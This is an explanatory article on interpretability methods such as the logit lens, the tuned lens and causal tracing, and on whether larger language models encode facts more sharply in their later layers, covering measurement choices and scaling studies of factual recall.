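# Do larger language models encode the same facts more sharply in their later layers?

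## What the claim says and how a model's layers are read

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. A factual prompt is a text whose correct continuation is a fact. Given the factual prompt "The capital of Hungary is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Budapest". The network computes these probabilities in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the intermediate result at any layer into a provisional prediction. When they do this for a small and a large model, the large one, which has more parameters and usually more layers, often seems to settle on the fact with more confidence, meaning a higher probability on its preferred answer.

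Suppose someone reads the layers of a 24-layer model and a 60-layer model as each processes the Hungary prompt. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | 24-layer model | 60-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| "Budapest" first becomes the top token | layer 15 (63% of the depth) | layer 40 (67% of the depth) |
| Its probability at three quarters of the depth | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Its probability at the end | 0.55 | 0.90 |

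The claim that larger models encode the same facts more sharply in their later layers bundles three statements:

1. The larger model gives the correct answer a higher final probability.
2. The answer emerges at a different depth in the larger model.
3. The answer's probability rises more steeply in the larger model's last layers.

These can differ, as they do in the table. The large model ends up far more confident, but "Budapest" emerges at nearly the same relative depth in both models, and both gain exactly 0.30 over the last quarter of their layers. The small model makes that gain in 6 layers and the large one in 15, so the small model's rise is steeper per layer.

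Much of the detailed evidence on how models recall facts comes from models with one to ten billion parameters, which researchers can inspect and run cheaply. People routinely extend those findings to much larger models. If facts emerge at different layers in larger models, or the last layers behave differently, a tool that edits or monitors facts at a layer chosen on a small model may target the wrong layer in a large one.

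### From text to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, each vector contains 1,600 numbers.

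The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL, and each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then takes a weighted sum of what those positions hold. At the final "is" of the Hungary prompt, for example, it can fetch information from the position of "Hungary". Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original length. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of an MLP whose weights turn the pattern for "Golden Gate Bridge" into an output that contains "in San Francisco".

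Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total for a token is that token's residual stream. After the last layer the model normalizes the total, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The product is one score for each token, its logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

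$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits changes the probabilities to roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The order of the tokens stays the same, so a distribution can get sharper without changing the most probable answer.

### The logit lens

Because every layer adds to one vector, there is a cheap way to look inside. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

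$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention block and $m^{\ell}$ that of the MLP. Apply this repeatedly, and the final vector $x^{L}$ becomes a sum that one can cut at any layer:

$$x^{L} = x^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \left(a^{k} + m^{k}\right)$$

The logit lens drops everything after the cut. It treats $x^{\ell}$ as if it were the final vector and applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding $W_U$ to it:

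$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(x^{\ell})\right)$$

So $p^{\ell}$ is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. At the last layer, no layers remain, so the lens returns the model's real output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that forbid a word, checks this for every prompt. When an answer spans several tokens, the study reads only the first.

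We can use the same sum to measure how much a single layer contributed to "Budapest", by multiplying that layer's output by the unembedding row for the token. The chapter on this method in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it direct logit attribution and says that in factual recall one layer often supplies most of the boost to the correct token. The calculation is exact only if we hold the scale of the final normalization fixed, because that scale depends on the whole sum.

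The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, with GPT-2 XL as the main example. Very early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. Later layers gave better candidates, and their distributions moved closer to the final one, often coming near it long before the last layer. By the middle layers, usually only a few candidates remained, though their order and probabilities could still change. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor" before later ones switched to the correct "oregressive". In a passage that repeats the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top candidate only in the very last layers, even though it had already appeared in the prompt.

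Those plots covered a few passages. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports averages over 204,800 tokens for a 12-layer model. The top token under the logit lens is correct 3.0% of the time after the first layer, 8.6% halfway up and 39.0% at the end. Individual prompts vary widely around these averages. "Lincoln" is the top token after "Abraham" from the first layer, while the right word in a sentence about the speed of light reaches the top only at the last layer. The average depth at which correct tokens emerge therefore depends a good deal on which prompts are included.

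The lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its output unchanged but make its intermediate readings gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, models tend to keep one coordinate system throughout because adding updates to a running total makes this easy, and because weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. Some models depart from this tendency. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other open model families, and proposes a trained correction for each layer. A gap between two models' curves may therefore only mean that the lens works better on one of them.

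Even with the correction, an early prediction is often just a common word rather than a faint version of the fact. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) sorted the top predictions of four models by how common each token is in English Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of top predictions, compared with about a third at the final layer. With little context to work from, a common word is the guess most likely to be right.

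### The standard account of factual recall

A lens gives the content of a layer and leaves open which parts of the network produced it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, went after the cause with a method they called causal tracing. It runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves every internal vector.
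2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts one clean vector back, at one token and one layer, and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large value means that this one vector carries much of the information the model needs for the answer.

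Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall stored properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers then copies them to the last token of the prompt.

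Geva and colleagues traced the route a year later in GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, using only prompts that the models completed correctly. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject over a window of middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Switching off early MLP blocks at the subject's last token reduced the share of subject-related words among the top 50 tokens decoded from that position by about 88%, while removing attention there reduced it by less than 30%. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's queries, at least one attention block's update to the last position had the answer as its top token.

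Together, these findings became the standard account. In the Hungary prompt, early and middle MLP blocks enrich the vector at "Hungary" with many things associated with the country, including Budapest. Information about the relation, "capital", reaches the last position. Later attention blocks then use the relation to extract "Budapest" from the enriched vector and move it to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

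Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Geva and colleagues measured enrichment with the logit lens, projecting vectors onto the vocabulary, and they note that this projection is only approximate, especially in early layers. Both papers also used GPT-style models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended the tests to 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, they again found strong effects in early MLP blocks. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the strongest effects were in early attention blocks instead. The evidence for that exception is mixed. Restoring early attention had a large effect, but severing it barely changed the result, so Choe and colleagues relied on a third intervention, zeroing the blocks' outputs, to decide in favour of attention. Even so, it seems doubtful that findings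 from a small model in one family apply to a large model in another.

### Encoding a fact and expressing it

The word "encode" is also ambiguous. A model encodes a fact if the information is present somewhere in its weights or vectors, while a layer expresses the fact if the unembedding decodes it as the next token. The logit lens measures only expression. *PatchLens* (2026) adapts such tools for non-experts, but notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information they rely on may never appear as a top token.

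The gap can be wide. In experiments by Geva and colleagues, the answers that attention extracted ranked about 1,000th, on average, in the subject vectors they came from. In the 28-layer model in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the target word's probability stays near zero through layer 21, and all the visible change occurs in the last six layers. This could mean that the model computes the word late, or equally that the relevant information was there earlier in a form the unembedding does not pick up.

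*MicroLens* (2026) reports a case of the latter kind in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google. The prompts lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. At the token "Dallas", the logit lens shows "Texas" among the top words only from layer 22, while a different readout, the J-lens, shows it from about layer 7. The earlier reading is convincing because an intervention that replaced "Texas" with "California" at that token made the model answer "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the state in its computation well before the logit lens could decode it.

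*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this distinction. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and defines knowledge of the question under a given scoring method as the share of pairs in which the method scores the correct answer higher. Two phrasings of the right answer and five wrong answers make ten pairs, so a method that scores the correct answer higher in eight of them gets 0.8. An external method can use only output probabilities, while an internal method can also use the model's hidden vectors. The paper's internal method is a linear classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal score exceeds the best external score.

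On about 1,700 questions, the internal score was higher in all three models tested, by an average of 40% in relative terms. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, which are almost the same size, so something other than parameter count must cause much of the gap.

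*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) infers whether a model encodes a fact from the model's answers, not its internals. Across 4 million responses from 13 models, it finds that larger models encode more of the facts tested, with GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoding 95–98% of them. Even these two models often fail to recall facts they encode, mostly when the fact is rare or the question asks for a known relation in reverse. A large model that gives "Budapest" a higher probability than a small one may therefore store the fact better, or it may store it equally well and retrieve it more reliably, and the probability alone does not show which.

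## Measuring confidence and the layer where an answer emerges

A lens reading is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, so a 48-layer model yields 48 lists of perhaps fifty thousand probabilities for a single prompt. Comparing two models requires reducing each list to one number, then using those numbers to identify the layer at which the answer appeared. Both steps can be done in more than one way, and the choice of method can reverse the result of the comparison.

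### Measures of sharpness

Here $p_i^{\ell}$ is the probability of token $i$ under a lens at layer $\ell$, $p_i^{L}$ is its probability in the model's final output, and $a$ is the correct answer token. The table applies five common measures to three invented readings of the Hungary prompt. Reading A gives 0.50 to "Budapest", 0.45 to "Vienna" and 0.05 to "Prague". Reading B gives 0.50 to "Budapest" and 0.10 to each of five other cities, including "Vienna" and "Prague". Reading C gives 0.90 to "Vienna", 0.06 to "Budapest" and 0.04 to "Prague". The model's final output gives 0.80 to "Budapest", 0.15 to "Vienna" and 0.05 to "Prague".

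| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | $p_a^{\ell}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Rank of the answer | $1 + \#\{i : p_i^{\ell} > p_a^{\ell}\}$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy, in bits | $-\sum_i p_i^{\ell} \log_2 p_i^{\ell}$ | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 |
| Margin of the top token over the runner-up | $p_{(1)}^{\ell} - p_{(2)}^{\ell}$ | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| KL divergence from the final distribution, in bits | $\sum_i p_i^{L} \log_2 (p_i^{L} / p_i^{\ell})$ | 0.30 | 0.58 | 2.62 |

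Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the reading equals the model's final output and grows as the two become more different.

Only entropy and margin strictly measure sharpness, and they rank A and B differently. A has lower entropy because only two tokens have substantial probability, while B has a wider margin because its top token is far ahead of every other token. C is the sharpest by both measures, but its top answer is wrong. Unlike entropy and margin, answer probability and rank depend on which answer is correct. KL divergence depends only on the model's own output, so it would also reach zero for a model that ends on "Vienna".

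Some of these measures can't be compared directly between models. The highest possible entropy is $\log_2$ of the vocabulary size, which is about 15.6 bits for GPT-2 and 17.9 bits for a model with 250,000 tokens. KL curves also depend on how confident the model's final output is. If an early layer spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, its KL divergence is the maximum entropy minus the entropy of the final output. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a model whose output has an entropy of 3 bits starts at 12.6 bits, and one whose output has an entropy of 1 bit starts at 14.6. The second curve has further to fall only because the model ends up more confident. Rank is the most robust of the five measures in one respect, because it is the only one that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a common positive factor.

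Published plots differ in which of these measures they show. *PatchLens* describes the conventional lens heatmap as showing the top token in each cell plus one number, which may be a probability, a rank or an entropy. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) plots one sentence in GPT-2 three ways, by maximum probability, cross-entropy and KL divergence. Maximum probability is the probability of the top token, whether or not that token is correct, so a dark cell may mark a confident mistake. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) tracks KL divergence across the Qwen-2.5 family and adds a simpler measure, the overlap between a layer's five most probable tokens and the final layer's five.

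### Rules for the layer of emergence

Most studies date the arrival of an answer by one of three rules. Let $r^{\ell}$ be the rank of the answer at layer $\ell$.

1. First entry into the top $k$: the lowest $\ell$ with $r^{\ell} \le k$.
2. Last entry into the top $k$: the lowest $\ell$ from which $r \le k$ holds at every layer up to the end.
3. Threshold crossing: the lowest $\ell$ with $p_a^{\ell} \ge \tau$, for example $\tau = 0.5$.

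First and last entry differ whenever a token reaches the top rank, loses it and later regains it. Some tokens never regain it. In the 12-layer model of *Darkness Visible*, 47% of correct tokens reach the top rank at some layer under the tuned lens, but only 39% hold it at the end, so about 8% of all tokens would emerge under first entry but never under last entry. Kongmanee found that when GPT-2 answers questions from several documents, the distance between first match and final settlement is larger if the relevant document is in the middle of the prompt than if it comes first or last. A study that reports only first entry would miss most of that effect.

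The cutoff $k$ can matter as much as the rule. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for traces of an abandoned premise in models that have conformed to a majority. When only the top 10 tokens count, its main score is 0.12 for one model and 0.00 for the other three. With a cutoff of 500, the four scores range from 0.21 to 0.70. Some studies also compare the answer with fewer tokens. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the four options of a multiple-choice question only against each other, so an option can rank first even when thousands of other tokens outrank it in the full vocabulary. With this rule, the answer will usually appear to emerge earlier than it would if all tokens were ranked.

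A probability threshold also causes a problem when models differ in size, because it makes the layer where an answer seems to emerge depend partly on the model's confidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a small model correctly answers "Budapest" with a final probability of 0.45, without crossing the threshold at any layer. If the analysis drops such prompts, it compares the small model's most confident answers with a much broader set from the large model. If it assigns them to the last layer, the small model appears to reach its answers later because it is less confident.

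### The tuned lens

All of these rules depend on the readings, and the logit lens often reads early layers poorly. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give two main reasons. First, if the layers that the logit lens drops add roughly the same vector whatever the text, the model can come to rely on that constant, and without it the unembedding receives an unfamiliar kind of input. Second, representations drift, so the same feature may lie along different directions at different depths. In Pythia-12B, the statistics of the vectors become less alike the further apart two layers are, and layer 4 introduces two dimensions with variance so large that they dominate the rest.

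The resulting errors can be large. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the logit lens often ranks the input token first in more than half the layers. After "The capital of Hungary is", that would be "is" again. Averaging predictions doesn't remove the errors. Belrose and colleagues averaged the predictions at each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B over a large amount of text and found that, at most layers, these averages differed from the average of the model's real outputs by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By contrast, the average outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits. The logit lens can therefore distort average predictions far more than a 75-fold difference in model size changes them.

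The tuned lens inserts a trained correction before the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

The matrix $A_{\ell}$ turns the directions that layer $\ell$ uses into those the unembedding expects, and the vector $b_{\ell}$ supplies the missing constant. Together they form an affine map, which Belrose and colleagues call the translator for that layer. It starts out as the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged, and training then adjusts it to minimize

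$$\mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p^{L} \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) \right) \right]$$

averaged over ordinary text. The model itself stays frozen, and no correct answers enter the training. The only target is the model's own final distribution, which removes the incentive to learn facts that the model does not know. The training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on eight GPUs.

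Belrose and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX, with up to 20 billion parameters. They scored the readings by perplexity, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the token that actually follows. The tuned lens had consistently lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its curves also varied less among the Pythia and GPT-NeoX models. The smaller variation may be the more useful result for comparing model sizes, since it suggests that part of the difference between models' logit lens curves comes from the lens itself.

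As a check on the resulting depths, they defined the prediction depth of a prompt as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. This is last entry with $k = 1$, applied to the model's own prediction. In Pythia-12B, they correlated this depth with how late in training the model's answer had settled. The correlation was positive in all 11 tasks under the tuned lens, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, but negative in two of them under the logit lens.

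The correction generally moves emergence earlier. In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens ranks the correct token first 16.2% of the time after six layers, while the logit lens reaches a similar 17.0% after eight. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a bigger shift for a prompt built on "It was the best of times". The first visible signs of the completion appear six layers earlier, but the word "worst" still reaches rank one only in the last three layers. So the choice of lens may change the emergence layer a lot under a lenient rule but hardly at all under a strict one.

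Differences in how the lens is built can make comparisons between model families unreliable. Belrose and colleagues included the model's last layer in the lens for GPT-Neo but not for GPT-2, OPT or Pythia, so a GPT-Neo reading includes a step of the model's own computation that readings from the other families lack.

### Prediction or computation

The training target is also the method's weak point, because a translator scores better by using any pattern that correlates with the eventual output, whether or not the model has computed the answer yet. Suppose that at layer 10 the last position encodes "Hungary" and "a capital comes next", but no attention head has fetched "Budapest". The translator may have learned that this combination tends to end in "Budapest", in which case the lens will rank "Budapest" first. The lens would then predict the output correctly but misrepresent what the model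 had computed by layer 10. A single affine map trained on general text cannot memorize every fact this way, so how often this happens has to be measured.

Existing checks give mixed results. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the vector that most affect the tuned lens, replaced each with its average value, and ran the rest of the model. In Pythia-410M at layer 18, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This makes it unlikely that the lens relies on features the model ignores. It does not settle the Hungary case, because the model does use the "Hungary" feature.

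Gupta and colleagues tested the timing more directly. They copied a vector from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", into the same layer of a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they copied the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. In three of four models, this switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options at the top. It did not match in Llama3-8B, where the lens showed lower-case variants of the letters, or the non-option "neutral", in the top places, which delayed the measured transition.

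Evidence from steering, which adds a vector to a layer to push the output towards a target, favours the simpler logit lens over the tuned lens. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the tuned lens made geography answers much more readable at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, raising the paper's score from 0.26 to 0.70. But when each lens was used to choose the layer to steer, the tuned lens did well only on geography, and the paper concludes that the raw logit lens measures exactly what steering uses. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested sequences whose true next-token probabilities are known. Tuned lens readings at intermediate layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's final output was, even though the tuned lens is trained only to imitate that output.

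The lens also complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. The translator's matrix has as many rows and columns as the vector has numbers, so it has about 2.6 million weights per layer for GPT-2 XL and 16.8 million for a model with vectors of length 4,096. A larger matrix can learn more correlations, so if answers seem to emerge earlier in a wider model, some of the difference could come from the lens.

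### Two lenses on one hallucination

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, show how much the two lenses can differ on the same tokens. They wrote more than 30,000 prompts, with several wordings for each fact, and looked for facts that the 32-layer Llama2-7B-chat got right under one wording and wrong under another. For example, the model completes "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but completes "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

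For each pair of prompts, the study tracked the first tokens of the right and wrong answers through the layers. Under the logit lens, the right answer emerged first, and the wrong one appeared almost at the end. Under the tuned lens, the right answer emerged at about the same depth as under the logit lens, but the wrong one was present from the first layer. Averages by type of fact showed a similar pattern, with the tuned lens showing right answers at around layer 20 and wrong ones earlier, while the logit lens showed wrong ones only in the last two layers. So the order in which right and wrong answers emerge depends on which lens is used.

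Jiang and colleagues take the early tuned lens signal to mean that the model guesses from shallow layers, without ever retrieving the fact, and converts its guess into a decodable form only at the end. That is plausible, but the signal in the Barrow example may simply reflect word frequency. The first token of the wrong answer is "not", a very common word, and Gupta and colleagues found that common words dominate early tuned lens readings. A high early probability for "not" may therefore have nothing to do with Isaac Barrow. Their checks suggest that this pattern reflects the early layers rather than a fault in the lens, since "the" remained one of the most frequent early predictions even after they cut its weight in the training loss by a factor of 1,000.

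The same data also show why the choice of rule matters. On prompts the model got wrong, the correct token still ranked first under the logit lens in up to 31% of cases, compared with 78% on prompts it got right. Both figures use the best intermediate layer for each type of fact and average the results. A first-entry rule would count the answer as having emerged in those failed cases, while a last-entry rule would not, because later layers pushed the token back down.

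Which lens is better for telling right from wrong answers depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect hallucinations from the shape of the probability curve. For the 7B chat model, it reached 83.9% accuracy with logit lens curves, 85.4% with tuned lens curves and 87.9% with both, so each lens provided information that the other did not. For Pythia-6.9B, the logit lens alone did better than the tuned lens, at 82.4% against 76.4%, and combining them did not help. A finding about emergence is more reliable when both lenses show it.

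### Layer count and relative depth

Even with the lens fixed, comparing models of different depth requires a common scale. In a hypothetical example, a 24-layer model and a 48-layer model both answer the Hungary prompt correctly.

| | 24-layer model | 48-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| "Budapest" enters the top 10 | layer 18 (75% of depth) | layer 33 (69% of depth) |
| "Budapest" passes a probability of 0.5 | layer 20 (83% of depth) | layer 45 (94% of depth) |
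| Layers between the two events | 2 | 12 |
| Layers left after passing 0.5 | 4 | 3 |

The large model meets both rules at a later layer than the small model. As a fraction of total depth, it meets the top-10 rule somewhat earlier and the probability rule later, so the gap between the two points is much larger. This pair of curves could therefore support a claim that facts emerge either earlier or later in larger models, depending on the rule and how depth is measured.

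The layer where an answer emerges can be reported as a layer count, which is the number of steps the computation has taken, or as relative depth, which is the share of the model's layers used so far. If recalling a capital took a fixed number of steps, the layer count would stay constant across model sizes and relative depth would shrink as models got deeper. If models instead spread the same process over however many layers they have, relative depth would stay constant. These hypotheses are hard to tell apart in a study that reports only one of the two measures.

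A larger model does not always have more layers: Qwen2.5-3B has 36 and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports onset in these models both by layer number and as a percentage of depth, though for probes of uncertainty rather than lens readings. On one set of hard factual questions, the onset was at 15% of the depth in both the instruction-tuned 3B model and the 7B base model, which is layer 5 in the 3B model and layer 4 in the 7B model.

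Small differences in how depth is measured can also produce apparent effects. *What do your logits know?* (2026) divides each layer's index by the model's highest index, while others divide by the number of layers. If the layers of a 24-layer model are numbered 0 to 23, layer 18 is at 78% of the depth by the first convention and 75% by the second. One layer is about 4 percentage points of depth in that model and 2 in a 48-layer model. The gap between 75% and 69% in the table is only about a layer and a half of the 24-layer model, which a single prompt could easily produce by chance.

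### Answers of several tokens

So far the answer has been one token. Many answers are not, and the probability of a longer one is a product:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(t_j \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

A lens at the end of the prompt gives only the first factor. The others require readings at later positions, once the earlier tokens are in place. Gupta and colleagues split correctly answered facts by answer length and tracked when each token first reached the top rank under the tuned lens. In Pythia-6.9B, single-token answers reached it at about layer 15 on average, and the first token of a longer answer at about layer 25. For three-token answers, the averages were roughly layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. Later tokens can be easy to guess from earlier ones, as "City" is after "New York". Gupta and colleagues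 suggest that the first token is hard because the model must anticipate the rest of the answer to choose it. Longer answers may also tend to be rarer names, so some of the delay could come from rarity rather than length.

This makes the tokenizer a confounder. Suppose one model's tokenizer keeps 80% of the answers in a test set whole, and another's keeps 40% whole. If answers emerged in both models at the same layers as in Pythia-6.9B, layer 15 for whole answers and layer 25 for split ones, the averages would be layer 17 for the first model and layer 21 for the second. Tokenization, not a difference in how the models recall facts, would cause the four-layer gap. Vocabulary sizes differ enough to make this a real concern, from 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 to over 250,000 for BLOOM.

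Many studies, including that of Jiang and colleagues, track only the first token of an answer, which causes another kind of error when different answers share that token. If the token is "New", a rising curve could mean New York, New Delhi or New Orleans. A probability of 0.7 for "New" might combine 0.4 for one city and 0.3 for another, and so overstate the model's confidence in the fact. A tokenizer that splits "Budapest" into "Bud" and "apest" would create the same ambiguity with other words that start with "Bud".

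Combining the tokens into one score does not fully solve the problem. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses single-token labels for its layer-by-layer analysis because the relationship between a layer's vector and the score is then exact up to rounding. Pooling several tokens makes that relationship approximate and changes both the calibration and the scale of the scores.

The cleanest remedy is to keep only facts whose answers are a single token in every model being compared and which every model answers correctly. Studies usually keep the facts that each model answers correctly on its own, which tests each model on a different set of facts. Gupta and colleagues had 1,385 single-token facts for GPT-2 XL and 1,868 for Llama3-8B, and for the first token of three-token answers they had 98 and 353. Applying both conditions leaves mostly short, common names that even the weakest model answers correctly,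 so the comparison is fair only for easy facts.

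## How recall of facts grows with model size

Larger models answer more factual prompts correctly, regardless of what their intermediate layers look like. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) measured this in 31 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters: seven Pythia, four GPT-2, eleven Qwen3 and nine Ministral-3 models. Each model continued 2,146 short prompts about capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. A response counted as correct if the answer appeared in its first ten tokens.

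Recall rose with size in every family. Pythia went from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion, and the Qwen3 base models went from 28% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion. Pythia gives the cleaner comparison because all its sizes trained on 300 billion tokens, so extra data can't explain the difference. Size is a poor predictor of recall across families, since Ministral-3 Base reached 78% with no more than 14 billion parameters.

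The averages also combine very different results for different types of fact. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more of the capitals and official languages right. On book authors, the GPT-2 models and every Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0%. Most of the growth above 1.4 billion parameters must therefore come from harder relations than the one in the Hungary prompt.

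A model that scores 0% may still have learned something. Fouilhé and colleagues also compared the probability of the true answer with that of a random wrong one. The true answer was more probable at least 50% of the time for every model and relation, even where the model never produced it, and they conclude that the parameters favour the correct answer. But guessing would also give 50%, so the weakest results are not evidence of knowledge. Some of the higher results could come from loose associations, such as a French title making a French author more likely.

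### When the prompt contradicts the fact

The main experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* puts a false statement before the question, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model can then answer from memory or from the prompt. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often overall, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory, but the wording of the question often mattered far more than size. After the false statement, Qwen3-14B almost never gave the true capital in the question format. When the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it favoured the true capital 95% of the time. (The abstract puts the largest swing at 80 percentage points, while the results give 95.)

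Recall appears steadier when there is no conflict. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared questions that closely followed a source text with more natural rewordings, and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests across 13 models. Rewording can still change whether a model recalls an individual fact, as in the prompt pairs Jiang and colleagues collected, but changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

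Fouilhé and colleagues also looked inside the models, using the logit lens on 500 prompts about capitals in each condition. At every layer they computed the average gap

$$\Delta_{\ell} = \log p^{\ell}_{\text{London}} - \log p^{\ell}_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

with the appropriate pair of cities for each prompt. In all the families, the memorized and in-context answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This fits the standard account, in which later layers bring the answer to the last position.

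The prompt contains a competing answer and the gap compares only two tokens, so the gap does not measure how confident a model is in an isolated fact. The denominator of the softmax cancels in the subtraction, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 give the same gap as 0.0005 and 0.00005. A large gap in the later layers can therefore occur even when most of the probability is on other tokens. The next section covers layer-by-layer readings of facts without a competing answer in the prompt, which are better suited to the question.

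### Scholarly references in models of 1 to 405 billion parameters

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested recall over a wider range of sizes in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad ones like "Education" to narrow ones like "School dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service, SourceVerify, looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the records it found. A separate language model judged whether the reference was relevant. The quality of each reference, from 0 to 1, is the product of these two scores.

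The main analysis covers 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all of them dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Their average quality rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count ($R^2 = 0.794$). Llama models scored above that line, and Gemma and Qwen models scored below it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and the larger Gemma 3 27B scored 0.22, so comparing only those two could wrongly suggest that recall falls with size. Qwen3 8B scored just 0.05. Scores also differed between two Llama versions with 70 billion parameters each, at 0.61 and 0.45.

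Smith and colleagues then added the topic. As a stand-in for how often a topic occurs in the training data, they used $S$, the number of works on it in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly publications. The fitted curve is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

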